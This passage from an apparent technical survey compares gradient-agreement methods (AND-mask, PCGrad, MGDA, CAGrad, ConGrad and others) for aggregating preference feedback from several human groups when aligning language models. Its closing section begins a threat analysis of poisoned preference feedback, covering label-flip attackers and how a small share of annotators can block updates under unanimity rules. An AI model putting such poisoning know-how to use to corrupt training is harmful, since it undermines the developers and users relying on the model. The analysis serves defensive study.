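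With 100 labels, a ratio of 0.1 becomes 1, and a group's sign is correct 84% of the time (assuming normally distributed noise). All five groups have the correct sign with probability 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42%. The full results are:

| Labels per group | All five signs match | At least four match |
|---|---|---|
| Any number, no shared preference | 6% | 38% |
| 25 | 16% | 54% |
| 100 | 42% | 82% |
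| 400 | 89% | over 99% |

How often the groups' signs match depends on the number of labels used to compute each gradient, usually those in one batch rather than the whole dataset. A batch of 125 comparisons divided among five groups gives each group 25. With so few labels, requiring unanimity would block 84% of changes that all the groups want. Developers can reduce the problem by accumulating gradients over many batches before comparing signs, but this means fewer updates for the same amount of computation. Adding groups without adding labels makes the problem worse. With ten groups and 100 labels each, all the signs match only 18% of the time.

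*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) similarly notes that when a mask compares a single model's current gradient with its recent ones, disagreement may reflect noise rather than a real change of direction. The survey recommends logging the share of parameters that pass the mask and the typical size of the update after masking. For a group mask, the share is easy to interpret because it can be compared with the share expected by chance, which is about 6% for a unanimity test among five groups.

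### Tests on images and games

Parascandolo and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew which pattern the network should learn. Two input numbers placed each example on one of two interlocking spirals, and the spiral determined the correct label in all 32 groups. Another 32 numbers also revealed the label in a way that was easy to learn, but that way differed for each group and was useless on the test data. Networks trained with standard techniques for preventing overfitting did no better than chance on the test data. Only the AND-mask reached perfect accuracy, and its best threshold was τ = 1. Without a mask, the network did not learn the spirals until the researchers increased the number of groups to 1,024.

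They then used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and treated each photograph as its own group, with 80 in each batch. When they replaced all the labels with random ones, an ordinary network memorized them, but raising the threshold slightly above zero quickly prevented this. When the labels were correct, networks learned to classify new photographs with or without the mask, although performance declined as the threshold rose.

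In a third test, they randomized 25% of the labels. The ordinary network memorized the wrong labels, and its accuracy on new photographs peaked early and then fell. With the mask, accuracy rose slowly but steadily, and the network predicted the true category for most of the mislabeled photographs. The best threshold was only 0.2, which means the gradients from at least 48 of the 80 photographs had to agree.

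The last experiment used CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. A network learned to copy an expert player's moves on 64 levels, and the researchers tested it on 2,000 others. They tried 1,024 combinations of settings with the mask and another 1,024 without it. The ten best runs with the mask had a lower test loss than the ten best without it, and the five best runs with the mask used thresholds between 0.36 and 0.47.

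These results suggest that strict unanimity works when the shared pattern is completely reliable, and that noisier data needs a much lower threshold. The label-noise experiment is the closest to human feedback, because careless annotators resemble random labels. But the mask would treat annotators who honestly disagree the same way as the 25% of CIFAR-10 labels that were wrong, even though those annotators might represent a quarter of the population.

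Later tests were less favorable. In *SAND-mask*, Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021) tested the AND-mask on DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets. A typical task is to train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then classify sketches. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The last column shows accuracy when developers can use the new kind of image to choose settings, which they normally can't do.

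| Method | Settings chosen on training groups | Settings chosen on the test group |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 66.6 | 68.7 |
| AND-mask | 65.5 | 67.5 |
| SAND-mask | 64.6 | 67.2 |

The AND-mask beat plain training on only one of the seven datasets in each column, and by less than a point. Each DomainBed dataset has only a handful of groups, and a preference dataset divided by country or language might too, so these poor results are at least as relevant as the good ones with 32 or 80 groups.

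Shahtalebi and colleagues also repeated the spirals test with 16 groups. When they chose settings on the training groups, the AND-mask reached 88.0% and plain training 45.8%. When they chose settings on the test data, plain training reached 94.2%, close to the AND-mask's 97.3%. Plain training could apparently find the right pattern too, and the mask's main advantage was that it did so without using the test data to choose settings.

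### Softer masks

A yes-or-no rule often leaves few parameters to update. If gradient signs were random, five groups would not all agree on about 94% of parameters. Shahtalebi and colleagues call regions where very little can be updated "dead zones", since a model that starts in one may get stuck. They add that a tiny, uncertain gradient entry can change sign and block a parameter's update for every group. The AND-mask's accuracy on the spirals fell when they added noise to the data, and it varied with the model's random starting point.

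Their alternative, the SAND-mask, multiplies each averaged update by

max(0, tanh((|average sign| − τ) / σ²)),

where σ² is the variance of the groups' entries divided by the square of their mean. The tanh function rises from 0 towards 1, so an update passes almost untouched when the signs agree and the sizes are similar, and shrinks when the sizes vary. With τ = 0.5, the five-group update for accuracy stays at 0.40, bluntness drops from 0.14 to under 0.003, and the term stays at zero. A minority with one strong concern does even worse than under the AND-mask. The formula also has an odd feature at τ = 1, where it blocks everything, because the average sign can't exceed 1.

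Tenison, Sreeramadas and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Masked Averaging for Federated Learning*, use a gentler version of the rule, treating each participant in federated learning as a group. Parameters that meet the threshold get the full average update, and the others get the average multiplied by the absolute value of the groups' average gradient sign. At τ = 1, the five-group update becomes 0.40 for accuracy, 0.084 for bluntness and 0.036 for the term. E's concern still moves, at a fifth of its former speed.

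Tenison and colleagues adopted this version because the strict mask slowed training too much. They report consistent improvements over plain averaging on standard federated datasets, particularly when participants' data differ. In their proof that training converges, the bound on the number of rounds is about four times as high with a mask as without one if each parameter has at least a 50% chance of passing at each round. The proof assumes that parameters pass at random, independently of the data, but real disagreements between groups are persistent, so some parameters might never pass a strict mask.

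It is unsettled whether a mask should consider size as well as sign. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) studies how to transfer what one model learned in fine-tuning to another pre-trained model. Keeping only the changes whose signs matched a gradient estimate from the new model worked consistently better than using a mask that also considered size. It also worked slightly better than flipping the mismatched changes to the estimated sign, probably because the estimates were noisy.

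### Momentum and Adam

Most training adjusts gradients before applying them. Momentum moves each parameter by a running average of its recent gradients. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also divides each parameter's step by the typical recent size of its gradient. Both can undermine a mask that developers apply to the gradients beforehand.

With momentum, a parameter keeps moving after it is blocked. At the common setting of 0.9, the running average falls by a tenth at every step, so the parameter moves by 0.9 of its last unblocked step, then 0.81, and so on, for a total of nine times that step. Shahtalebi and colleagues found that the AND-mask needs momentum to carry the model through dead zones, and that it failed on the spirals without it. But this leftover movement applies changes that the groups agreed on several steps ago and may dispute now.

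Adam also partly undoes a mask by dividing each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Suppose a parameter passes the mask only once in 100 steps, with a gradient of the same size each time. The typical size Adam calculates is then a tenth of what it would be if the parameter always passed, so each permitted step is ten times as large and the parameter moves at 10% of full speed instead of 1%. The same division limits how much a group can gain by exaggerating. If a group multiplies its gradient by ten at every step, the divisor increases too, although the group can still reverse the direction of the average.

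Masking the final step avoids the first problem. In *Cautious Optimizers*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) cancel an optimizer's proposed step for every parameter where it conflicts with the current gradient. They prove that a small enough step then can't increase the loss. The same idea works for groups at τ = 1 if we keep a parameter's proposed step only when it moves the parameter in the direction that currently lowers every group's loss. This restores the guarantee, because every product in the earlier sum is then positive or zero again.

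Developers still have to decide whether the optimizer's running averages should include disputed gradients. Joo, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers*, found training more stable when the averages included every gradient, even those of parameters that the mask had skipped. If developers do the same with groups, gradients from a disputed majority preference accumulate in the averages and affect the size of the next permitted step.

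In CoinRun, Parascandolo and colleagues used a version of Adam that processes one game level at a time. It keeps a running average of the sign of each parameter's gradient and updates the parameter only if the absolute value of that average is at least τ. This suits training code that can handle only one group per step, but the method can skip a parameter either because the groups disagree or because its gradient changed direction during training.

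Masking also makes the overall update smaller. Parascandolo and colleagues often found it helpful to compensate by dividing each layer's surviving updates by the fraction of its parameters that passed. In the five-group example at τ = 1, this triples the change in accuracy to 1.20. In a large layer where only 6% of parameters pass by chance, it would multiply the noise by 16. Parascandolo and colleagues suggest that very large layers may need a milder correction.

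Weight decay is a standard technique that shrinks all parameters slightly towards zero. Parascandolo and colleagues got better results by applying it separately after the mask. In preference learning, however, this would move disputed parameters away from their values in the reference model, so leaving them unchanged requires masking the decay too.

### Evidence from language models

The nearest use of the invariance idea in alignment relies on a penalty rather than a mask. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, modified RLHF so that a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model would perform evenly across two groups of conversations. A classifier repeatedly sorts conversations into the two groups so that the difference in reward between them is as large as possible. The language model then learns to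 maximize its average reward minus a penalty for that difference. On conversations where the model is doing poorly, the method also relaxes the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model.

Human evaluators compared the new model with one trained by standard RLHF. On questions designed to elicit harmful answers, they preferred the new model in 38.7% of cases and the standard one in 25.8%, with ties in the rest. On requests for help, the figures were 28.5% and 10.8%. Without the group penalty, and with GPT-4 as the judge, the advantage on the first set of questions nearly disappeared (31.1% against 30.1%).

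But these groups consist of easy and difficult conversations scored by a single reward model, and no annotator's preferences conflict with another's. The method also equalizes how well the model does in each group rather than updating only where their gradients agree, so the model might still learn something that only one group needs.

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, tested sign agreement on a language model. They had GPT-4.5 rewrite reasoning problems in four settings (mathematics, medicine, law and science) while preserving the logic, then trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the worked solutions, treating each setting as a group. On ARB, a reasoning benchmark whose problems were unlike those in training, plain averaging scored 75.1%, the AND-mask 77.3%, and the researchers' own soft mask 79.4%. The gaps were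 similar on two other benchmarks.

The soft mask multiplies each averaged update by e^(−cV), where V is the variance of the groups' entries and c is a constant, set to 0.5 in the experiments. Unlike a sign test, the mask depends on the absolute size of the gradients. It would keep about 95% of the bluntness update in the five-group example and 94% of the update for the term. Individual entries are usually far smaller in a large model, so the mask would keep nearly everything unless the developers rescaled the gradients or chose a much larger constant.

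Switching from the soft mask to the AND-mask lowered scores by exactly 2.1 points on all three benchmarks, and several other changes also had nearly the same effect across the three. Noisy measurements are rarely this uniform, so a replication would be useful. The design is also ideal for a consensus method, because the four versions of a problem share the same logic and the differences between their gradients are mostly irrelevant to solving it. This is a fair model of annotators who are all trying to judge the same fact, but not of people who want different things.

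A sign-agreement mask might improve a model just because it skips some updates, so an experiment needs to compare it with a random mask that keeps the same share of parameters, as well as with plain averaging. Joo and colleagues trained Llama models from scratch, skipping half the updates at random and doubling the rest to compensate. When they chose parameters individually, this reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 22.64 to 21.73 for a model with 130 million parameters. They explain that random skipping discourages steps in directions where the loss curves sharply. Pre-training differs from preference learning in many ways, so the effect might not carry over, but the random mask is easy to test.

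Cheng and colleagues also provide evidence that the choice of parameters matters in practice. They used LoRA, a common and efficient way to fine-tune large models. It freezes each weight matrix and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two much thinner matrices. The researchers computed how changes to the thin matrices affect the full matrix, applied the mask there, and converted the result back. Comparing signs or variances on the entries of the thin matrices is the more obvious approach, since training changes those entries, but masking them directly lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on average, more than removing the mask altogether did. Their explanation is that two groups can conflict over the product even when their gradients for each factor look compatible.

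## Comparing whole gradients instead of single parameters

A sign-agreement mask such as the AND-mask checks each parameter separately, so its result can change when developers describe the same model with different parameters. Other methods compare the groups' entire gradients, starting with the dot product, the sum of products used earlier to calculate each group's gain from a step. A small gradient step for one group also helps the other if the dot product of their gradients is positive, and hurts it if the dot product is negative. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients gives the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions).

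In the five-group example, A and E both want accuracy (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16) but disagree about bluntness (0.3 × −0.5 = −0.15), and A is nearly indifferent to the term that offends E (0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009). The dot product of their gradients is 0.019, so they narrowly count as compatible. E's dot products with B and D are also positive, at 0.082 and 0.001. Only C, which wants the most bluntness, conflicts with E, with a dot product of −0.071 and an angle of about 97 degrees between their gradients.

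### Projecting the conflict away

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", for networks that learn several tasks at once. With groups in place of tasks, a training step goes like this:

1. Compute every group's gradient, and make a working copy of each.
2. Take one group's copy, g, and go through the other groups in random order. If the dot product of g with another group's original gradient h is negative, replace g by g − (g·h / |h|²) h, where |h| is the length of h. This makes g perpendicular to h. Otherwise leave g alone.
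3. Do the same for every group, then average the copies.

In the example, C's gradient changes from (0.3, 0.4, 0.01) to about (0.32, 0.37, 0.06), and E's changes from (0.4, −0.5, 0.9) to (0.49, −0.39, 0.90). The other three stay the same. The new average is (0.42, 0.16, 0.19), close to the plain average of (0.40, 0.14, 0.178).

Comparing whole gradients preserves E's concern about the term because dot products take the size of each entry into account. The tiny entries of B and D are enough to block the change under a mask, but they contribute only −0.018 and −0.009 to B's and D's dot products with E.

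E would like the result for bluntness less, because the model becomes slightly blunter than under plain averaging. This happens because the sum of the five projected gradients equals the sum of the originals with a weight of 1.28 on C, 1.06 on E and 1 on the rest. PCGrad therefore gives both conflicting groups more weight, and the one with the shorter gradient gains more.

A dot product can also hide a disagreement. Without the accuracy column, E would conflict with all four other groups. With it, the shared interest in accuracy outweighs the dispute over bluntness in three of the four pairs, so PCGrad leaves those three alone. Groups giving feedback on a language model presumably all want fluent and relevant answers, which could keep most dot products positive and make PCGrad nearly identical to averaging.

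The choice of parameters still matters, though less than it does for a mask. Rotating the parameters makes no difference, but rescaling them can. For example, if developers measured bluntness in units that doubled every group's entry in that column, E would again conflict with all four groups.

With two groups, a small enough PCGrad step never makes either worse off. With three or more, this is not guaranteed, because removing one conflict can bring back another. For example, if three gradients of equal length are 120 degrees apart, making the first perpendicular to the second and then to the third causes it to conflict with the second again. Yu and colleagues randomize the order of the projections so that no group always comes last.

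Comparing whole gradients has a clear statistical advantage because it pools evidence from every parameter. In the earlier example with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1 and 25 labels per group, a unanimity test passed only 16% of the changes that all five groups wanted. If every parameter has that ratio, the expected cosine between two groups' gradients is 0.2, and with independent noise across millions of parameters, the measured cosine would almost never be negative. With 100 labels per group, the expected cosine rises to 0.5. Real noise isn't independent, since one odd comparison shifts many parameters together, so the true advantage is smaller.

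### Helping the group that gains least

Instead of repairing conflicts pair by pair, developers can look for a single direction that helps everyone. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted an older method for this, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), to deep networks. MGDA chooses group weights α₁, …, α_d, none negative and adding up to 1, that minimize

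|α₁g₁ + … + α_d g_d|²,

and then moves the model along the resulting weighted average. If the shortest possible average isn't zero, it improves the loss of every group for a small enough step. If it is zero, the model is at a Pareto stationary point, where no small step helps all groups at once.

With two groups, a direct formula gives the first group's weight as (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / |g₁ − g₂|², cut off at 0 and 1. For more groups, Sener and Koltun use the Frank-Wolfe method, which starts with equal weights and repeatedly moves weight toward the group that the current average helps least.

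In the five-group example, MGDA gives C a weight of 0.80, E a weight of 0.20 and the other three nothing. The update is (0.32, 0.22, 0.19), and every group gains, including the three with no weight. Splitting E into three identical groups wouldn't change the update, because the copies add no new averages to choose from. With the AND-mask or plain averaging, the same split could change it. But MGDA also ignores how many people each group contains, and if one group is entirely indifferent, its gradient is zero and training stops for everyone.

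Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, proposed a compromise between MGDA and averaging called CAGrad. If g₀ is the average gradient, CAGrad chooses the update d that makes the smallest of the dot products g₁·d, …, g_d·d as large as possible, subject to

|d − g₀| ≤ c|g₀|.

The constant c limits how far the update d can be from the average gradient g₀. At c = 0 the method is plain averaging, and as c grows the update's direction approaches MGDA's. Searching over millions of parameters would be impractical, so CAGrad searches for one weight per group. It chooses the weights that minimize g_w·g₀ + c|g₀||g_w|, where g_w is the weighted average of the groups' gradients, and then sets d = g₀ + c|g₀| g_w/|g_w|.

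The table compares the methods on the five groups, with c = 0.5 for CAGrad. Since the updates differ in length, the last column shows the smallest gain of any group divided by the length of the update.

| Method | Factual accuracy | Bluntness | Avoiding the term | Smallest gain per unit of step | Group that gains least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.39 | C |
| PCGrad | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.39 | C |
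| CAGrad | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.43 | C and E |
| MGDA | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.43 | C and E |
| AND-mask, 4 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.21 | E |
| AND-mask, 5 of 5 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | C |

All three whole-gradient methods do better than either mask for the worst-placed group, meaning the one whose loss falls least. That group needn't be the smallest or the one with the most at stake. Under plain averaging it is C, a member of the majority, and E gains the most. E's gradient is long, so even a partial step in its direction lowers its loss a lot. As a result, CAGrad and MGDA make the model blunter relative to the length of the step.

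The theory also gives reason for caution. Liu and colleagues prove that CAGrad with c below 1 converges to a point where the gradient of the average loss is zero, which is also where plain averaging stops. They intended this, because in multi-task learning the average loss is usually the real goal and conflict is an obstacle to reaching it. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that conflicting gradients aren't harmful by themselves, but cause trouble when one is much longer than the other and the loss also curves sharply. For gradients as unequal in length as C's and E's, one of their conditions for PCGrad to beat averaging in a single step requires a cosine of −0.75 or lower, but the actual cosine is −0.13.

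If groups want different things, minimizing their average loss faster doesn't change the final compromise, at least when the loss has a single minimum. PCGrad and MGDA can reach a different compromise, but nobody chooses which one. For two groups with bowl-shaped losses, Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad reaches either the lowest average loss or a point where the two gradients are exactly opposite. The gradients are exactly opposite at every trade-off where neither group can gain except at the other's expense. On a small test problem, Liu and colleagues found that PCGrad and MGDA stopped at different trade-offs depending on where training began, while plain gradient descent got stuck in two of five runs. In preference learning, training begins at the reference model, so that model's existing leanings would help determine which group gains.

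### Choosing examples that match a consensus

The closest application to preference learning uses gradients to choose the training data, not to change the updates. In *CONGRAD*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained two language models, Llama3-8B and Gemma2-2B, to follow instructions in ten languages, treating each language as a group. They had 1,000 prompts, 100 per language, mostly machine-translated from English.

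No human gave any feedback. In each of five rounds, the model wrote four responses to every prompt and scored them itself. The best and worst responses formed a preference pair, and the researchers trained on the pairs with a version of DPO that discourages long answers. From the second round on, ConGrad filtered the pairs first:

1. During the previous round, keep a running average of each language's gradient.
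2. Apply PCGrad to the ten averages and add up the results to get a consensus gradient.
3. Compute the gradient of each new preference pair and its cosine with the consensus gradient.
4. In each language, train on the half of the pairs with the highest cosines.

The cut applies within each language, so no language loses more than half of its data. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's responses with those of the original model. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model after the fifth round, averaged over the ten languages.

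| Pairs used for training | Llama3-8B | Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.5% | 59.5% |
| Random half | 66.3% | 57.3% |
| Half with the largest gap between the model's own scores | 70.6% | 61.8% |
| Half that best matches the consensus (ConGrad) | 73.2% | 66.4% |
| Half that matches it least | 64.3% | 56.3% |

The last two rows show that the cosine measures something useful, but it is less clear that it measures agreement between languages. On Llama, choosing pairs by the gap in scores, which ignores other languages, achieved more than half of ConGrad's improvement and was slightly ahead of ConGrad in rounds three and four. On Gemma, ConGrad led from the third round on, peaking at 69.2% in the fourth before declining.

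The results for separate training also show little sign of a large conflict between languages. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on one language at a time, with ten times as many prompts in that language, the average win rate was 66.1%, about the same as for joint training. On Gemma, separate training did far worse (38.1% after five rounds), so the languages evidently helped each other more than they interfered. ConGrad may work largely by removing badly scored pairs, whose gradients would be a poor match for any sensible average. Selecting pairs by how well they match their own language's gradient would test this, but Li and colleagues didn't include that method in their comparisons.

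The benefits extended beyond the ten languages. On Hindi, which was absent from training, Llama's win rate was 73.8% with ConGrad and 65.0% without filtering. When the researchers added Latvian, Lithuanian, Slovenian and Slovak, which Llama supports poorly, ConGrad beat unfiltered training on all four by 1 to 11 points. Scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

The preference pairs ConGrad removed may be the most informative result for human groups. It rejected a Chinese pair whose prompt asked for a description of a dinner for a special occasion. The preferred response described a family reunion with dumplings and a grandmother's secret recipe, and the other described a fantasy banquet with roast beef. Li and colleagues call this valid data that conflicts with the consensus. ConGrad also rejected an English pair in which the better response relied on puns. So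 the filter removes some preferences because they belong to one culture, even though a model could satisfy them in Chinese without affecting its English. Since the preferences came from the models themselves, the experiment measures interference between languages and gives no direct evidence about people who disagree.

### Leaving out gradients that don't fit

Gradient agreement filtering is a simpler and stricter method that drops a whole gradient if its direction differs too much from those already accepted. Chaubard, Eddy and Kochenderfer (2024) designed it in *Beyond Gradient Averaging in Parallel Optimization* for parallel training, in which each processor computes a gradient from its own small batch of data. The method starts a running total with one randomly chosen gradient, then goes through the others and adds each one only if one minus its cosine similarity with the total is at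 most a set threshold. If it adds none of them, it skips the update.

The researchers tested filtering on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, using two batches of 100 photographs per step. With correct labels, filtering raised accuracy on new photographs by only 0.2 percentage points. With 30% of the labels randomized, accuracy was 54% with filtering and 40% with averaging. With 60% randomized, it was 39% with filtering and 20% with averaging. On a version with real human labels, 40.2% of which were wrong, filtering reached 61.4% and averaging 52.1%. The network trained with averaging had memorized all its training labels, while the one trained with filtering fitted only 59.6% of them.

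This is good evidence that gradient agreement can filter out human error as well as artificial noise. But every photograph here has a correct category, as in the AND-mask's test with random labels, whereas many preferences have no correct answer.

The best threshold with noisy labels was 0.97, so a gradient needs a cosine of only 0.03 to join. When this threshold is applied to the five groups in alphabetical order, the result depends heavily on which group the method starts from. If it starts from A, B, C or D, the other three of these join, but E is excluded because its cosine with their total is 0.014. The update is then (0.40, 0.30, −0.0025), and the model learns nothing from E. If the method starts from E, all the others join, and the update is the plain average. Chaubard and colleagues acknowledge that the order matters. For groups of people, chance would decide at each step whether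 the update includes a minority's gradient.

### Weighting sources and objectives

Two other studies bring these ideas closer to standard preference learning by reweighting the sources of feedback. In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on five preference datasets covering helpfulness, harmlessness, general conversation, answers based on web searches, and summaries. Their method, MORE, includes examples from every dataset in each batch and uses the MGDA formula to choose the datasets' weights. It computes each dataset's gradient only for the reward model's last layer, then makes one update to the whole model using the reweighted loss.

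MORE made little difference to how often the reward model picked the response that people preferred. With a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, accuracy on the helpfulness and harmlessness data was 72.3%, against 72.4% with ordinary mixing. MORE did improve calibration, reducing the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 2.8 to 1.4 percentage points. Zeng and colleagues then used each reward model to pick the best of four responses and fine-tuned a language model on the chosen responses. GPT-4 preferred the language model trained using MORE in 45% of cases and the one trained using ordinary mixing in 32%, with ties in the rest.

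Zeng and colleagues attribute this gain to calibration, but that can't be the whole explanation. Picking the best of four responses depends only on their order, and a model can become better calibrated without changing that order. MORE must also have ranked some responses differently. The datasets contain different kinds of prompts, so a large enough model can learn them all without compromise, and Zeng and colleagues found that mixing the datasets did hurt larger models less. But extra capacity doesn't help when two groups want different answers to the same prompt.

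Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that harder case in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. Their method, RACO, computes a separate DPO loss for each objective and combines the gradients with a modified CAGrad. Developers first give each objective a weight, and g₀ is the weighted average of the gradients. CAGrad then corrects g₀ using a second set of weights. The researchers found that CAGrad often gave an objective far more weight in this correction than the developers had assigned, so RACO caps each correction weight at the assigned one.

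In one experiment, Chen and colleagues compared RACO with a weighted sum of the losses and with AMoPO, another method for combining DPO losses. The objectives were the quality of Reddit summaries, as judged by people, and brevity, for which the shorter summary always won. The two objectives favored opposite summaries in 60% of about 93,000 pairs. With 80% of the weight on quality, all three methods improved quality on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, but only RACO also improved brevity.

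They measured progress on each objective as σ of the difference between the log-probabilities of the winning and losing summaries, averaged over pairs. On a pair where the objectives disagree, one objective's score is σ(u) and the other's is σ(−u), which add up to 1. Any rise in the sum of the two averages must therefore come from pairs where the objectives agree. Much like the method of Shirali and colleagues, which trains only on unanimous labels, RACO seems to learn more from these pairs, but it doesn't discard the rest.

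RACO's results on safety were more mixed. The researchers trained four models on data labeled separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and GPT-5.1 compared the responses, giving priority to harmlessness. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, RACO won more than half the comparisons against both rival methods on all four models (53% to 77%). With equal weights, it won slightly less than half in three of the eight model-and-rival pairings. The best value of c varied from 0.4 to 0.8 across models, so developers would have to search for it.

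These are two objectives, one of which is a mechanical rule about length. The proof that the cap speeds up training also covers only two objectives. With more groups, the cap can work against the purpose of CAGrad. In the five-group example with equal weights, CAGrad's correction gives C a weight of 0.89 and E a weight of 0.11. RACO would cut C's weight to 0.2, which leaves E with a much larger share of the correction. The update becomes (0.56, 0.18, 0.34), and C's gain per unit of step falls to 0.36, below its 0.39 under plain averaging. This benefits E, but with different gradients the cap could equally limit the help that goes to a minority.

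### Does avoiding conflict stop training too early?

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, object to methods that never make any objective worse. Such a method stops at the first point where no step improves every objective, which they call a "risk-averse equilibrium". A model that is better for everyone may exist nearby, but reaching it could require one objective to get worse for a while.

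Pareto-Lenient Consensus is an alternative that works within reinforcement learning. For each word the model generates, every objective has an advantage, a number that shows whether the word did better or worse than expected on that objective. If objective k has a negative advantage, the method calculates S, a weighted sum of the other objectives' advantages. When S is positive, the method multiplies k's negative advantage by 2/(1 + e^(S/τ)), where τ is a temperature setting, not an agreement threshold. This factor shrinks as S grows, so k's negative advantage counts for less when the other objectives gain more.

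Suppose five equally weighted groups judge a word. Four give it an advantage of 0.1, and the fifth gives it −1. The total is −0.6, so plain averaging discourages the word. With τ = 0.05, a value that worked well in the experiments, S is 0.2 and the fifth group's objection shrinks to 3.6% of its size. The total becomes about +0.36, so training encourages the word. The method therefore favors a majority with mild preferences over a minority with a strong one, even where averaging would have protected the minority.

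Tan and colleagues expect this leniency to fade as the others run out of gains, though they acknowledge it might persist for a long time. Fading is plausible when the objectives can eventually be reconciled. When they can't, every real compromise between opposed groups counts as a trap to escape under the definitions. This is because, at a point where the weighted gradients cancel out, the gain still available to the others at k's expense equals the length of k's own weighted gradient, which is near zero only if k is close to its own optimum.

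They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to be both helpful and harmless. Another language model gave its responses an average rating of 7.49, compared with 7.03 for GAPO, a method based on MGDA. One of the two models trained on a single objective scored 7.13, above GAPO, which supports the complaint that strict conflict avoidance gives up too much. But the temperature τ had an erratic effect. In a test with humor and helpfulness, the combined score was 2.72 at τ = 0.05, 1.66 at 0.5 and 2.38 at 1, so some of the differences between methods may be noise.

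Another way to avoid an early stalemate is to combine only people whose updates are compatible. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026) groups users by which objective they are furthest from satisfying, then by how the balance between objectives needs to change. The method trains a shared starting point for each group, which users adapt with 20 examples of their own. In a preliminary test with 15 users, a measure of the range and quality of the available trade-offs was 0.820 with this method and 0.728 with training for each user alone. The comparison shows that sharing helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from the grouping.

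### The cost of keeping gradients apart

Ordinary training adds each comparison's gradient to a single running total. The AND-mask needs two totals, and gradient agreement filtering needs one total plus the gradient being checked. PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad need the dot product of every pair of groups' gradients, or 45 dot products for ten groups. The simplest way to compute them is to hold all the groups' gradients in memory. For a model with eight billion parameters, at two bytes per number, each group's gradient takes 16 gigabytes, so ten groups take 160.

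Computing the gradients can also be slow. In multi-task learning, every task usually needs its own backward pass, the calculation that produces a gradient, over the same data. Sener and Koltun estimate that this multiplies training time by roughly the number of tasks. Preference groups often need less computation, because each comparison belongs to one group and needs only one backward pass. But if every group has judged every pair, each pair needs one backward pass per group.

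Researchers have found several ways to economize:

- Sener and Koltun compare gradients with respect to the network's internal representation of the data instead of its parameters. One backward pass then suffices, but the network must have a separate output layer for each task.
- Liu and colleagues compute separate gradients for a random sample of the tasks at each step and treat the remaining tasks as one.
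- MORE looks only at the last layer, so it can miss conflicts deeper in the model.
- ConGrad stores the running average for each weight matrix as the product of two much thinner matrices. For ten languages on Gemma2-2B, this takes 3.3 gigabytes per processor, at the price of some error in the gradients.
- Pareto-Lenient Consensus avoids group gradients altogether by comparing advantages, though it needs a reward model for every objective.

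Li and colleagues report that ConGrad increased the total running time for five rounds by only about 10%, from 62 to 69 minutes. Generating and scoring responses took most of that time, but developers with a fixed set of human judgments wouldn't need to do either. For them, the increase would be closer to 54%, because filtering and compression added 92 seconds to a round in which DPO training alone took 169.

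## Protecting training against poisoned feedback

So far, the groups have reported their feedback honestly, apart from one imagined case in which E sent −5 for bluntness instead of −0.5. In practice, some feedback may come from people who want to change the model for their own ends. Updating only where groups agree seems like a natural defense because no group can produce agreement alone, but whether it works depends on what the attackers control and how they are spread across the groups.

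### What attackers control and what they want

An annotator who chooses between two responses supplied by the developer controls only the label. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker of this kind, who reverses up to K labels in a fixed dataset. A user who writes a prompt and then rates the answers also influences what the comparison is about. In federated learning, a participant sends parameter changes directly and can send ones that no honest set of comparisons would produce. *FedSECA* (Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues, 2024) adds that outsiders might intercept honest updates on their way to the server and alter them.

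*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) describes a proof that, for some simple models, attackers can cause any harm by writing false data that they could cause by sending false gradients. The proof assumes that attackers can write whatever data they like, which ordinary annotators can't.

Attackers also differ in their goals. Most studies of federated learning consider sabotage, where a competitor wants the training to fail, but developers would notice a failure quickly. Steering the model toward a particular behavior is harder to notice because the model may otherwise work normally.

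Other attackers may only want to prevent a change, which a strict consensus rule makes easier. Suppose 60% of honest annotators in each of five equal groups favor a change. Attackers who make up just over a sixth of one group can reverse the sign of that group's gradient, which blocks the update under a unanimity rule. This takes only about 3.4% of all annotators, compared with just over a sixth under plain averaging.

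### Poison in one group or in all of them

Suppose five groups each supply 400 labels, and each label contributes +1 or −1 to a parameter on which honest annotators share no preference. An attacker controls 200 of the 2,000 labels and makes each of them +1.

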